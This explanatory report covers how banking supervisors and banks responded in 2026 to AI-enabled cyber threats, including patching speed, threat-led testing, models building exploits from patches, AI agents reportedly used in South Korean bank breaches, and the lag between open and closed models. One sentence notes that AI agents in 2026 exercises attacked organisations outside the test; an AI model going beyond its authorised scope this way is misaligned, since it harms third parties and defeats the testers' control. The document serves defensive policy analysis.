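The European Central Bank (ECB) directly supervises the largest banks in the euro area. In the letter *Addressing AI-enabled cybersecurity threats* of 7 July, supervisory board chair Claudia Buch (2026) gave the chief executives of these banks until 31 October to submit an action plan. Each plan had to contain concrete measures, the resources for them, the people responsible and a timetable.

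In the short term, the ECB wanted banks to apply more patches and apply them faster, improve their monitoring, and check that they manage their suppliers well enough for the new conditions. It wanted them to start with internet-facing systems, including third-party software and open-source components. In the longer term, it wanted banks to replace or protect unsupported systems, add layers of defence, and improve crisis management and recovery.

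The annex suggests that banks could change their approval rules so that urgent fixes go in quickly without destabilising the service, and write the same arrangements into suppliers' contracts. Boards should check whether they have enough staff and money for the extra patching. Banks also remain "fully accountable" for the risks of services they outsource. A bank that uses the invented payment service would have to know how quickly its supplier could repair it, and have a stopgap ready.

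Buch didn't require banks to scan their code with AI. The annex says AI tools could complement ordinary scanning where appropriate, after a thorough assessment of their risks and under human oversight. European banks would have struggled to meet a stricter demand before Anthropic widened access to its Mythos models in August.

Banks also had to address, without delay, relevant weaknesses that earlier inspections had found. This is a sensible place to start because the supervisor already has a list of these flaws.

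The ECB gave the banks some relief in return. It postponed its annual questionnaire on technology risk from September 2026 to February 2027 and offered to consider changes to on-site inspections case by case. A bank might also get more time for outstanding repairs outside the priority areas if those repairs would occupy specialists needed for the priority work.

The ECB promised to compare the banks' plans and share its conclusions with them. It was still assessing the plans on 9 November, according to its *Written overview for the exchange of views* (2026).

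Such a comparison can show that one bank allows 20 days for an urgent patch when similar banks allow three, but it compares only the banks' targets. A bank that meets a three-day target for 60% of its patches may leave more flaws open than one that meets a ten-day target for 98%. The ECB's supervisory teams will monitor progress on the plans, and they could ask each bank for its actual repair times, including the slowest.

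### Deficiencies at 92% of lenders

On 19 November the ECB published the results of its annual review, in which it examines each bank's risks and gives the bank scores. *Meccanismo di Vigilanza Unico* (Banca d'Italia, 2026) reports that the review covered 108 banks. *ECB finds cyber and ICT weaknesses at most EU banks* (Walker, 2026) reports deficiencies at 92% of lenders and poor supervisory scores at nearly three-quarters. If both shares refer to all 108 banks, about 99 had deficiencies and about 80 had poor scores.

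The 92% is the share of banks with at least one deficiency, which need not be a dangerous hole in their code. It can be an incomplete inventory, a weak contract with a supplier or a recovery plan that nobody has rehearsed. The share also rises quickly with the number of things examiners check. If they checked 50 controls at each bank and every control had an independent 5% chance of being deficient, 92% of banks would have at least one deficiency, although the average bank would pass 95% of the checks.

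The scores are more worrying because they reflect a judgement about how much the weaknesses matter. But they don't show whether banks were getting better or worse at repairing flaws in 2026. The results came out 19 days after the deadline for the action plans, too soon to show whether the plans had worked.

The number of findings also depends on the examiners' skill. The European Banking Authority (EBA, 2026) reported in February that supervisors across the EU had made notable progress in assessing banks' technology risk, largely because of DORA, but still needed to invest more. An examiner who understands software will find weaknesses that a less skilled one missed a year earlier, even if the bank hasn't changed.

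### European warnings that add no new rules

The European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB) monitors risks to the EU's financial system as a whole. It can warn authorities but can't order a bank to do anything. It raised its assessment of systemic cyber risk from "elevated" in March to "severe" in June, according to its report *Frontier AI models could strain cyber resilience in the financial system* (2026).

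The ESRB's *Warning on systemic cyber risks stemming from frontier artificial intelligence models* (2026), published on the same day as the ECB's letter, explains the concern. Banks mostly patch in response to periodic updates and announcements of flaws. This works as long as flaws appear slowly enough for a bank to test each patch. If too many critical patches arrive at once, a bank may have to choose between leaving flaws unpatched and testing less, which risks an outage. The board adopted the warning on 25 June, almost five months before the US outages to which hurried patches may have contributed.

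The board also describes three inequalities. The leading AI companies are outside the EU, so European authorities and banks depend on foreign decisions about access. Attackers can use a new model immediately, while defenders have to keep services running and follow rules. Well-funded banks can adapt faster than small ones, because much of the cost is fixed and specialists are scarce.

The European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB) wants the EU and its member states to have timely access to new AI models, and warns against arrangements that favour certain kinds of institution or certain countries. But neither the ESRB nor a bank supervisor can make an American company grant that access. Supervisors can do more about the inequality between banks, for example by telling other banks what a large bank found when it tested software they also use.

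On 31 July the three European Supervisory Authorities (ESAs), which coordinate the supervision of banks, insurers and financial markets, issued a joint statement, *Toward a consistent and risk-based approach for ICT risks* (2026). The ESAs list possible actions in an annex but say these aren't additional requirements. They go further than the ECB's letter by suggesting, for example, continuous scanning for flaws, and automatic patching of high-risk systems with enough testing and a way to roll back.

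They also recommend keeping source code confidential to slow attackers. This suits banks, whose code is already mostly secret, but it gives limited protection because attackers can also use a model to analyze a compiled program or test a running service.

The most useful part of the statement may be its plan for suppliers. DORA lets the ESAs directly oversee technology companies they have designated as critical to the financial sector. The ESAs have asked relevant companies how they are preparing for frontier AI, and expect to cover the subject in their 2027 examinations. Supervisors can learn more from one examination of a large cloud provider than from a hundred banks' descriptions of it. The supplier of the invented payment service, with several dozen customers, might be too small to count as critical, in which case its customers would have to question it themselves.

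### How a threat-led test works

DORA requires financial institutions selected by the authorities to undergo a threat-led penetration test at least every three years. Britain's scheme, CBEST, dates from 2014 and follows much the same sequence. The Bank of England and the other UK financial supervisors use it to test the firms that matter most to the financial system.

The bank first forms a small control team, which agrees with the supervisor on the services to test. Under DORA, these must be critical or important, such as payments. The staff who defend the network don't know about the test, because the supervisor wants to see how they normally behave.

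In the next step, *intelligence*, an outside company studies which criminals or states might attack the bank and how they work. It also checks what these attackers could learn from public sources, such as administrators' names, exposed login pages or a password in an old file.

The testers and the control team turn the intelligence into *scenarios*, and DORA's detailed rules require at least three. One might have a criminal group enter through the customer portal and try to change payments. Another might start at a supplier with access to the bank's network, and a third with a dishonest employee who already has a login.

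The *attack on live systems* follows, and under DORA it lasts at least 12 weeks. The testers try to reach an agreed goal, such as the ability to send a payment from someone else's account. They can prove this without causing harm, for example by sending a payment between two test accounts. If they can't get past the outer defences, the control team can give them help, such as an ordinary employee's login, so that they can test the inner defences too. The report records where they needed help.

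The earlier example of three minor flaws, in the customer portal, the reporting service and the permissions file, shows why this is worth doing. A mock attacker isn't limited by the division between teams and might get from the portal to the payment data in a week. The test would also show whether anyone noticed the portal's server making odd requests.

After the test, the attackers and defenders review what happened together. The bank then writes a repair plan, and the supervisor follows its progress. Under DORA, the authority also confirms in writing that the test met the rules, so that other countries' authorities can recognise the test. This document doesn't certify that the bank is secure. CBEST doesn't give a simple pass or fail either.

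In its repair plan, the bank should block the route the testers took and ask why nobody noticed the requests. If it only blocks that route, the next testers may go unnoticed on a different one.

PwC Legal describes an ECB programme that includes, in addition to threat-led tests, on-site inspections for cyber and supplier risk and reviews of how banks manage technical changes and their dependence on cloud companies. An inspector who has read a test report knows which records to ask for and can check a year later whether the bank kept to its repair plan.

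### What a three-year test is worth when models improve in months

Suppose a bank finished its threat-led test in March 2026 and the testers failed to reach the payment service. Mythos Preview made that result much less reassuring a month later, but the bank might not have to repeat the test until 2029. On a three-year cycle, a bank's latest result is on average 18 months old.

A test that found nothing loses its value faster than one that found many weaknesses. If the testers couldn't get in, that result may be out of date once a new AI model is released, because the model might find a flaw they missed. A finding that a bank's alarms missed an intruder for nine days stays useful until somebody fixes the alarms. The same is true of findings about a network with no internal divisions, or an administrator who approves any request that sounds urgent.

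The ESAs accept part of this criticism. They say that even annual penetration tests may no longer be enough, and that resilience tests should evolve to include attackers who use AI. Neither their statement nor the ECB's letter shortens DORA's three-year interval. The ESRB expects to consider changes to testing frameworks but has announced none. DORA already allows an authority to ask a bank for more frequent tests, so supervisors wouldn't need a new law to shorten the interval for a bank at high risk.

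Annual tests for every bank would be difficult to staff. If all 108 banks in the ECB's review took the test every three years, there would be 36 tests a year. At 12 weeks per attack and 48 working weeks a year, nine teams could carry out the attacks. Annual tests would require 27 teams, while banks also want skilled people to check AI findings and fix the flaws. Each full test also occupies the bank's own specialists.

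Keeping the three-year test and adding smaller ones would be more practical. After each major change to a system, or when a much stronger AI model appears, the bank could have an AI agent repeat the old attack routes on a copy of the system and look for new ones. Such a test wouldn't show whether the defenders would notice an attack on the live network, but it could find new routes within days. If the agent gets much further than the human testers did, a supervisor could ask for a full test early.

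The full tests also need realistic attackers. A testing company without access to strong models with reduced safeguards will mount a weaker mock attack than those the bank may soon face. But an AI agent in a live payment system could attack organisations outside the test, as models did during exercises in 2026. For a DORA test, it would be safer to let the agent search for flaws and suggest the next step, and have a person approve every action on the live service.

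Australia's financial supervisor, APRA, deals with the timing problem more directly in CPS 234, an information security standard that has applied since 2019. It requires banks to test their security controls and to decide how often to do so partly by how fast vulnerabilities and threats change. A bank would have found it hard to justify keeping the same schedule after April 2026. But the standard leaves much to the bank's judgement, and a fixed interval is easier to enforce.

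The Hong Kong Monetary Authority has for years required banks with medium or high cyber risk to undergo simulated attacks based on intelligence about real attackers, under a scheme called iCAST. This requirement and Australia's both predate the events of 2026. The newer Singaporean and Australian documents that Buch recommended to European banks are government guidance on frontier AI and cyber security, and do not require banks to carry out tests.

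### Britain's plans to test recovery

In a joint statement on 15 May, the Treasury, the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority said that current models' cyber abilities were "already exceeding what a skilled practitioner could achieve", and at greater speed and lower cost. Insurance Journal's *UK Firms Should Take Steps to Limit Risks From Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that the three bodies told firms to plan for these risks and reduce them.

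In July the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) listed recent advances in frontier AI among the developments that had increased risks to financial stability. Firmer rules may follow. UK Finance (2026), the banks' trade association, notes that the Bank and its supervisory arm, the Prudential Regulation Authority, are preparing a consultation on how firms manage cyber and technology risk. UK Finance also expects banks to have less time to deal with flaws.

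The Bank is interested in recovery because a technical failure can become a financial one. If a bank can't make payments, other banks may not receive money they had counted on, and customers may start to doubt whether their own bank is safe. Liz Oakes told the KPMG and Fitch Ratings London Banking Summit, in a speech the Bank published, that operational incidents can spread through the financial system and harm more than the affected firm's own customers. She cited more than 200 nationally significant cyber incidents in Britain in 2025, up from 89 in 2024.

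Why Media's *Bank warns on rising risks despite UK resilience* reports that the Bank wants boards to use the lessons of two existing exercises. In SIMEX, firms and authorities respond together to a simulated crisis. The Cyber and Operational Resilience Stress Test examines how firms would withstand and recover from a severe disruption. The Bank plans to include frontier AI in its 2027 test of operational resilience.

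A test scenario for an AI-enabled attack should change the damage as well as the attacker, for example by having several systems fail at once. Suppose a bank has four main systems, each takes three hours to restore, and the same team has to restore them one at a time. If an attack at noon damages one system, payments can resume at three. If it damages all four, the last system returns at midnight, after the deadline for that day's payments. A test that damages only one system would miss this problem.

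Recovery specialists can be scarce across the industry. If ten banks have contracts with the same emergency response company, and it has enough staff for only three, each bank's plan still looks sound by itself. The supervisor can see all ten plans and ask the company how many clients it could help at once.

The scenario should also include a flaw that has no patch yet. Restoring a clean copy of the payment service would also restore the flaw, and the attacker could return within minutes. A firm would need a temporary fix before it reopened the service, or it would have to offer only limited payments. The Bank could ask firms to show which payments they could still make with their mobile apps switched off.

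A stress test proves more when firms carry out the recovery than when they only answer questions about it. In 2024 the ECB tested 109 banks on a hypothetical attack that had damaged the databases of their core systems. All of them answered questions, but only 28 also had to carry out a real recovery test and show evidence that it had worked. Such a test can reveal problems a bank didn't know about, such as backups it can't restore because the key to unlock them was on the damaged system.

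### The US pause of cyber examinations

In the United States, by contrast, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, were pausing some cyber examinations of the largest banks in May so that the banks could repair flaws. The Next Web's *US regulators pause bank cyber exams*, which relies on reporting by Bloomberg, says the banks with access to Mythos had set up internal teams to sort and patch what the model found. Jamie Dimon said JPMorgan had "hundreds of people doing it full time".

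The best argument for the pause is that examinations and repairs need the same specialists. Suppose an examination occupies 20 of them for six weeks at 40 hours a week. That is 4,800 hours, enough to check 2,400 findings at two hours each. The banks were also already changing the procedures that examiners would have checked, so parts of the examiners' report might have been out of date on delivery.

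The OCC was running its own trial of Mythos to learn what the model could do before resuming its examinations of how prepared banks were. An examiner who has never seen such a tool may not know whether 500 findings are many or few for a bank's code. Michelle Bowman, the Fed's vice chair for supervision, said regulators would keep focusing on critical developments and refining their approach to cyber security.

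One argument against pausing examinations is that a bank in a hurry is more likely to make mistakes, and an examination is one of the few ways outsiders can notice them. If the bank's inventory omits 5% of its servers, the bank may report that it has installed a patch everywhere while those servers are still open to attack. Its own repair team works from the same inventory and won't see the gap. The public can't check either, since banks publish almost nothing about their flaws and examination reports are confidential.

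A pause in examinations can also reward the wrong banks, because those with poor repair records gain most from not having to show them. A bank with well-organised repairs can produce its records in an afternoon. The regulators could have reduced this risk by asking for something in return, such as a weekly count of confirmed flaws and repairs. The Next Web mentions no such condition and no date for the examinations to resume, though it says examiners stayed engaged on cyber issues. There also seems to be no public US counterpart to the ECB's letter, which listed measures and set a deadline.

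The ECB recognised the same shortage of specialists but conceded less. It postponed a questionnaire and decided on inspections case by case, but still required banks to produce a plan and fix old weaknesses. That seems the better approach, because the supervisor gives up some paperwork but can still check progress. One advantage of the American approach was speed. US banks got relief in May, while the ECB wrote to its banks in July and was still reading their plans in November.

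A short examination could have served both aims. Examiners could pick 50 confirmed flaws at random, ask when the bank repaired each one, and check that the original demonstration no longer works. This would take a small team a few days. Examiners can also demand the test records for each patch, even when a bank won't publish them. Those records would help settle whether banks had cut their testing to install patches sooner, which the November outages left unclear.

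## Whether testing keeps pace with attackers

Examiners who retest 50 repairs can tell whether a bank fixed those flaws properly, but not whether it fixed them fast enough, because that also depends on how quickly attackers act. A bank can judge its speed by checking whether its exposure window is getting shorter, whether its backlog of serious flaws is shrinking, and whether it finds the flaws that attackers find.

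### Faster patching with a longer exposure window

Suppose a bank installs each patch 30 days after its release, and attackers need 20 days to build an exploit from it. The bank is exposed for ten days. A year later it patches in 15 days, but attackers with AI models need only two. The bank is now exposed for 13 days, even though it patches twice as fast. If attackers find the flaw four days before the patch comes out, the bank is exposed for 19 days, and four of those would remain even if it installed the patch at once.

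To tell whether it is keeping pace with attackers, a bank needs to compare how long it takes to repair each serious flaw with how soon attackers could exploit it. The bank can record when a working exploit became public, or when someone first tried the attack on its own systems. Both dates may be later than the first real attack, since a careful attacker leaves few traces.

Attackers were getting faster well before 2026. In *How Low Can You Go?* (2024), the security company Mandiant reported that, for flaws attackers first used after a patch existed, the average time from patch to attack fell from 63 days in 2018–19 to five days in 2023. It also found that attackers had used 97 of the 138 flaws it tracked in 2023, or 70%, before a patch was available. That percentage covers only flaws that attackers are known to have used, and they never use most flaws.

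Experiments in 2026 showed how much AI could shorten the time attackers need. Early in the year, finding a flaw was still much easier than exploiting it. In an experiment that cost Anthropic about $4,000, Claude Opus 4.6 built two Firefox exploits, which worked only in a test version of the browser with some of its protections removed. Anthropic estimated that finding a flaw cost about a tenth as much as exploiting it.

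Anthropic later gave Mythos Preview 18 recent Firefox patches, and it built working exploits from eight of them without help. From 21 patches for the core of Windows, whose source code isn't public, it built eight complete attacks that gave an ordinary user full control of the machine. More than half of the patches yielded nothing usable, but a bank can't tell in advance which ones will.

By October this no longer required a restricted model. Firefox's code is public, so a fix can appear in the repository before users receive the version that contains it. The research group Epoch AI gave such fixes to GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that the model produced working exploits for six Firefox releases at roughly $1,000 each, and that a victim would have had to click only once. Users can therefore be exposed before there is a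 patch to install. Mozilla usually keeps detailed bug reports private for several months after a fix, according to its *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026). This gives less protection to users who are slow to update if a model can work out the flaw from the fix alone.

The experiments measure what attackers could do, but for much of 2026 there was little sign that many were doing it. Software makers had issued patches at record rates since June, but on 22 September Martin wrote in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (2026) that nobody had yet observed a comparable rise in attacks. The security writer Adrian Sanabria had seen no increase in the use of zero-days either. In *There's now a Cyber Weapon Index* (2026), he guesses that attackers have no reason to look for new flaws because ones several years old still give them all the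 access they need.

If Sanabria is right, a bank gains more from closing its oldest known flaws than from responding to new ones a day sooner. But the lack of visible attacks is weak evidence of safety, because victims can report only the attacks they notice, and the Oracle flaw of January 2026 did not reach CISA's catalogue until August. Both writers also published just before the breaches in South Korea.

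### A growing backlog that may or may not matter

Suppose reviewers at a large bank confirm 400 flaws a month and developers repair 250. The backlog grows by 150 a month, or 900 in six months. But if attackers could exploit only 40 of each month's 400 flaws, a team that identifies those 40 and repairs them first can keep up with them and still repair 210 others a month.

The table shows the effect of imperfect triage, assuming that developers repair the flaws that triage picks out, choose their other repairs at random from that month's list, and don't return to flaws from earlier months.

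| Share of exploitable flaws that triage recognises | Exploitable flaws repaired each month | Exploitable flaws left after six months | Total backlog |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25 of 40 | 90 | 900 |
| 90% | About 38 of 40 | About 10 | 900 |
| All | 40 of 40 | 0 | 900 |

All three banks would report the same backlog to their boards, though one has 90 flaws an attacker could exploit and another has none. A more useful report would give the number of exploitable flaws, the age of the oldest, and the result of rechecking a random sample of the flaws set aside during triage.

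Some organisations now fix security bugs much faster than before. Mozilla fixed 423 in Firefox in April 2026, about as many as in the previous 14 months combined, according to CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes*. No bank should expect to match this, because banks have to wait for suppliers and maintenance windows, while Mozilla writes its own code and sends updates straight to its users.

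The Firefox figures also show why a backlog can grow suddenly. Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* credits Claude Opus 4.6 with 22 fixes, and most of the 271 flaws that Mythos Preview found soon afterwards were presumably in the code all along. A bank that had cleared its backlog in March could have faced a long one in April without changing any code. A backlog can also shrink because a bank has stopped searching. To see a trend, a bank should run the same model with the same budget on the same code at regular intervals, and count the flaws from each new model separately.

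### Whether both sides find the same flaws

Suppose a bank has repaired 95% of the flaws that an attacker could find in its systems, and an attacker finds 20 flaws independently of the bank. Each has a 95% chance of being one the bank has already repaired. The chance that the attacker ends up with nothing is:

0.95²⁰ = 36%

The attacker has at least one usable flaw in nearly two cases out of three. The bank would have to repair about 99.5% of the flaws for the attacker to fail nine times in ten.

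The calculation assumes that the 20 finds are independent. If all 20 come from one type of mistake, several will probably work if the bank's model tends to miss that type, and none will if the model handles it well. The attacker's chance of failing completely is then higher than 36%, but any break-in will be worse.

A bank can plant flaws or compare two searches to estimate what percentage of its software's flaws its tests find. It can't see which flaws attackers have found, so it has to rely on research into how often two parties find the same flaw. *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, RAND Corporation, 2017) examined more than 200 secret zero-day exploits and estimated that outsiders find and disclose about 5.7% of such flaws in a year. *Taking Stock* (Herr, Schneier and Morris, 2017) used public bug records for browsers, Android phones and a widely used encryption library,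 and put the rate at 15–20% a year.

The estimates differ partly because the flaws came from different sources. Specialists had chosen the exploits in the RAND study for their value, and the flaws they used were probably harder to find than the average bug in a public list. Even at the higher estimate, an attacker could keep most flaws secret for years.

Both studies date from when people did the searching, and the true rate is probably much higher now. In 2026, researchers using similar models were reporting the same Linux bugs on the same day. A higher rate makes early searching more useful to a bank, because its repairs remove more of the flaws that attackers would have found, and makes delay riskier, because an old flaw is less likely to stay unnoticed.

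### The South Korean breaches

Break-ins at South Korean financial firms came to light on 30 September. By 5 October, seven firms were affected and information on more than 67,000 people was exposed (Park, 2026, *AI-powered attacks on banks expose technological lag in Korea's financial cyber defenses*). On 14 October, the country's Financial Services Commission put the totals at 16 firms and about 100,000 personal records (Park, 2026, *AI-driven cyberattacks hit 16 financial firms, expose 100,000 records*). The victims included savings banks, payment companies and cryptocurrency businesses as well as large banks.

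The harm varied widely between banks. *How AI emerged as new threat in Korea's bank hacking crisis* (Lee, 2026) reports about 25,000 affected customers at Shinhan Bank, 119 at KB Kookmin Bank and 89 at Hana Bank. The Shinhan data included phone numbers, annual incomes and loan limits, which are useful for posing as a lender.

Customers also seem to have lost some confidence in the banks. Demand deposits at the five largest lenders fell 3% between 30 September and 11 October, from 675.5 trillion won to 655.4 trillion, according to *Banks race to ramp up AI defenses as deposits fall after cyberattacks* (Park, 2026). Deposits also move for ordinary reasons around the end of a quarter, so the breaches may explain only part of the fall.

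The evidence that the attackers used AI is fairly strong. Investigators found traces of ARTEX, a Chinese-developed tool that carries out penetration tests largely by itself. *Korea intensifies efforts to track hackers behind bank cyberattacks* (Lee, 2026) reports that CrowdStrike identified the models the attacker used with ARTEX as DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, GLM-5.3 and Grok 4.6, alongside separate sessions in Anthropic's Claude Code. CrowdStrike also described a possible Chinese-speaking attacker who was after money.

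In *South Korean officials believe AI agents were used to hack several banks*, Smalley (2026) calls the attacks on South Korean banks the first known example of AI agents hacking the financial sector, but quotes President Lee Jae Myung as saying only that "signs have emerged" of AI agents in at least some of them. It isn't clear how much a person steered the agents, or whether a skilled attacker without AI could have done the same more slowly.

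None of the named models was among the strongest of October 2026. GLM-5.3 was the best open-weight model for security work in Epoch AI's ranking, but it scored well below the leading closed models. Restricting access to the strongest models would therefore not have prevented these attacks.

Whether a sweep would have prevented the breaches depends on how the attackers got in, which is unclear from public accounts. *South Korea Probes Suspected AI Role in Bank Breaches* (Abdullahi, 2026) refers to exposed loan systems. Early coverage in The Korea Times also raised the possibility of credential stuffing, in which an attacker tries passwords stolen from other sites, and of attacks on banks' contractors and loan agents. The table covers these possibilities and one more that is common elsewhere.

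| Possible way in | Whether a code sweep would find it | Another safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| A loan page that doesn't check whose records a user requests | Probably, if the sweep covers that page | A penetration test of the live page |
| Passwords stolen from other sites | No, though it might find that the login page allows unlimited guesses | A second proof of identity at login |
| The account of a contractor or loan agent | No, unless it covers the contractor's software as well | Strict limits on what each account can read |
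| An old server missing from the inventory | No, because nobody would scan it | Regular searches from outside for the bank's machines |

Scanning source code reliably helps with only one of the four. *Banks scramble to respond to autonomous AI hacking threats* (Lee, 2026) reported in July, two months before the breaches, that South Korean banks were already deploying AI security tools. The banks may not have used those tools on the systems that the attackers reached, so the breaches don't show that the tools failed. They do suggest that, before buying another tool, a bank should ask which of its systems nobody has tested.

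The regulator's review gives some support to this reading. By 8 October, it had found security deficiencies at 130 of the 555 firms it had checked (23%), and a novel flaw wasn't needed to explain them. The European figure of 92% isn't comparable because the ECB's annual examination of each bank covers far more than a quick check after an emergency.

### The attack on the Department for Work and Pensions

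Less is known about the November attack in Britain. The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), which pays pensions and benefits to millions of people, detected unusual activity on Thursday 26 November and took a range of services offline. On Saturday it confirmed "an attempt to gain unauthorized access to our systems" (Pylas, 2026, *UK's biggest-spending government department confirms it was hit by a cyberattack*). Payments continued, and the department had no evidence that anyone had taken personal details.

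No public evidence links this attack to AI. Pylas mentions AI only as background, in reporting a warning that Richard Horne, head of the NCSC, gave earlier that month about attacks on critical infrastructure by 2028. ThreatRoundup's *DWP Confirms It Was a Cyber-Attack as the Benefits Portal Stays Dark* (2026) lists what was still unknown that weekend: how the attackers tried to get in, whether they got past the outer defences, and who they were. Nobody outside the investigation can tell whether there was a flaw in the code or, if there was, whether a sweep would have found it, and the attackers might instead have had an employee's password.

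If the official account holds up, monitoring caught the intruders early enough to protect the data, but the response left a benefits portal still down on Saturday, which affected claimants who needed it that weekend. A department that had divided its systems more finely might have been able to keep more of them running.

### The case for defenders

The disagreement about whether attackers or defenders gain more from AI is partly about which advantages will last. Yong (2026), in the Bank for International Settlements paper *When machines attack*, writes that frontier models help attackers by reducing the skill, time and money an attack takes, and help defenders by speeding up the discovery of flaws, the detection of intruders and the response to an attack.

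Defenders can read their own source code, while attackers often have only a compiled program or a running service. But this advantage is shrinking. Mythos Preview attacked Windows without its source code. Defenders also have no such advantage with open-source software, which everyone can read, or with most of the software a bank buys, because the bank can't read that source code either. The advantage is largest for programs that a bank wrote itself.

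Defenders also had earlier access to the best models in 2026, because Anthropic and OpenAI gave them to vetted organisations first. The value of this early access depends on how soon attackers get similar models.

The most hopeful argument is that the number of old flaws is finite. Mozilla's April article makes this point in its title, *The zero-days are numbered*. One of the bugs Mozilla fixed that month was 20 years old. Once such flaws are fixed, attackers can find new ones only when programmers make new mistakes.

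Repeated sweeps can greatly reduce the number of flaws in a bank's code without ever eliminating them, because programmers keep adding new ones. Suppose the code contains 1,000 flaws, and each month sweeps remove 5% of those remaining while programmers add 20. After a year about 720 are left, and the number eventually settles at 400, where the 5% removed equals the 20 added. If the bank halves the number of new flaws by checking code before release, the total settles at 200. Programmers who write more code with AI may add flaws faster. A better AI model can also find flaws that the old one would never have found, which changes the 5% rate.

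### The case for attackers

An attacker needs only one flaw that works, so a defender has to deal with all of them. In the earlier example, repair alone left only a 36% chance that all the attacker's finds would fail. But one flaw rarely gets an attacker all the way to the payments. Suppose the bank divides its network so well that an open flaw leads to payment data in only one case out of ten. Each of the attacker's 20 finds then succeeds with a probability of 5% × 10%, or 0.5%, and the chance that all of them fail is 0.995²⁰, or 90%. Repairing 99.5% of the flaws would give the same protection, but no sweep has come close to that. Dividing the network also gives the bank more chances to notice the intruder.

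Attackers don't have to worry about their agent crashing a bank's server, but if the bank's own agent crashes it, the bank's payments stop. In the blog post that Martin reported on in September, Dave Chismon, a chief technology officer at the NCSC, argued that defenders can't yet use AI as freely as attackers can. He therefore expects AI-enabled attacks to grow while automated defences struggle to keep up.

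South Korean financial firms must keep their internal networks separate from the internet, which also makes it hard to use AI services on those networks. After the breaches, the authorities considered relaxing the rule. That would let defenders use better tools but would also remove a barrier to attackers. Much of this caution is unnecessary, though, when an agent only reads code or attacks an isolated copy of a system.

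Attackers can harm a bank when other organizations are slow to patch. A bank that patches within a day may still be exposed through a supplier that takes a month, or lose money to fraud that uses data stolen from another lender. Sharing a supplier partly offsets this risk because one fix can protect all the supplier's customers, but only against flaws that somebody has reported.

*Decoding the cyber-AI nexus* (Wendelborn et al., 2026), an ECB article published on 16 November, predicts that AI will put defenders at a disadvantage at least in the near term, even at banks with strong security. According to the summary in EconoTimes' *ECB says AI could give cyberattackers an advantage over banks* (2026), cheap AI agents make attacks easier to launch, while defenders have to pay for the most advanced models, follow rules on how they use them and make decisions more slowly under regulation.

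The article's data on attacks aren't enough to establish its conclusion. They come from the European Repository of Cyber Incidents, which records publicly reported attacks that have a political dimension or involve critical infrastructure. It leaves out many ransomware attacks carried out for money, which a bank might worry about most. The repository also widened its inclusion rules in February 2023, which may explain part of the increase since then. The conclusion therefore rests mostly on the argument about costs, which is plausible but doesn't show how large the disadvantage is.

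The ESRB had reached a similar view in July. It presumes that the systems the financial sector relies on contain many undiscovered flaws, and that these may give attackers an advantage in the short to medium term. This is compatible with Mozilla's optimism, because a finite set of flaws is most dangerous before anyone has started fixing them.

Much of the disagreement comes from considering different defenders. Mozilla has its browser's source code, had early access to Mythos Preview and can update the browser directly on users' machines, so it has every advantage on the defenders' list. A small bank that buys all its software has hardly any of them. The ECB's pessimism is justified for such a bank, which will probably benefit more from dividing its network than from scanning.

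### How long defenders stay ahead

Early access to an AI model helps defenders most before attackers can download an open-weight model that is just as good. Nobody can withdraw such a model, monitor its users or stop them from removing its safeguards. Several groups have estimated how far open-weight models trail the best closed ones.

Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe Epoch AI's October estimate, which combines the results of various security tests into one score for each model. GLM-5.3 scored 160, about level with the best closed models of six to seven months earlier. GPT-5.4, released in March, scored 157, and GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview, both from April, scored 162 and 165. By October, the leading models had reached 171. Mantell and Stewart warn that some scores rest on only a few tests.

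The UK's AI Security Institute ran its own tests, described in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* On 70 short tasks, the open-weight model GLM-5.2 did about as well as closed models released four months earlier. On simulated attacks against a company network, it matched a closed model released almost seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap between open and closed models had been six to ten months. The institute repeated the comparison in December with a newer Chinese model and reported the results in *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026).

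| Estimate | Open-weight model | Comparable closed model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, July | GLM-5.2 (June) | Claude Opus 4.6 (February) on short tasks; Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) on a network | 4–7 months |
| Epoch AI, October | GLM-5.3 | Between GPT-5.4 (March) and GPT-5.5 (April) | 6–7 months |
| ECB, November | Chinese models | Mythos Preview (April), on simpler tests only | 4 months |
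| AISI, December | Kimi K3.1 Pro (downloadable since November) | Claude Mythos 5 (June) | About 5 months |

The estimates differ less than they appear to, because the lag is shorter on simple tasks and longer on hard ones. According to the ECB paper, only the most advanced models could manage the harder tests. But the December result came from three new simulated networks with stronger security measures than the earlier ones, so the lag on hard tasks may also be shrinking. Neither model, however, finished the institute's hardest network.

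CAISI, a US government centre that tests AI models, judged GLM-5.2 significantly less capable at security work than the strongest closed American models. *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) was therefore premature when it argued in June that freely available models had closed the gap and that nobody could still keep these abilities from criminals. It was right that those models were catching up, though, and the attacks in South Korea came about three months later.

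The lag protects banks less than its length in months suggests, because the lagging models cost less to run. In the institute's tests, a long attack on a simulated network cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. DeepSeek's model was weaker, but an attacker who doesn't care which bank they breach can try it on about 70 banks for the price of one attempt with Opus.

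The lag also starts when the closed model comes out, whether or not a particular bank can use it. A Glasswing member that began with Mythos Preview in April had about seven months before anyone could download Kimi K3.1 Pro. A bank that first got a Mythos model through Claude Security in August had about three. If *a* is the delay before a bank gets access, *s* the time it needs to scan, *r* the time it needs to repair the serious flaws and *L* the lag, the bank finishes before attackers catch up only when:

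*a* + *s* + *r* < *L*

The bank needs two months to get access, one to scan and two to make repairs, or five months in total. It finishes six weeks early if the lag is six and a half months, but a month late if the lag is four.

Six months is enough time for a bank to scan its internet-facing programs, repair or block the worst findings, remove old passwords from its repositories and rehearse restoring its payment service from a clean copy. The first British pilot scanned nine organisations' public code in one month. At 250 repairs a month, a bank could make 1,500 in six months, which is enough if it chooses them well.

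Six months is too short to replace a mainframe ledger. If each ledger repair takes 45 working days and the same few specialists have to do them one after another, they will finish two in that time. The bank would protect the ledger better by using the time to limit which machines can reach it.

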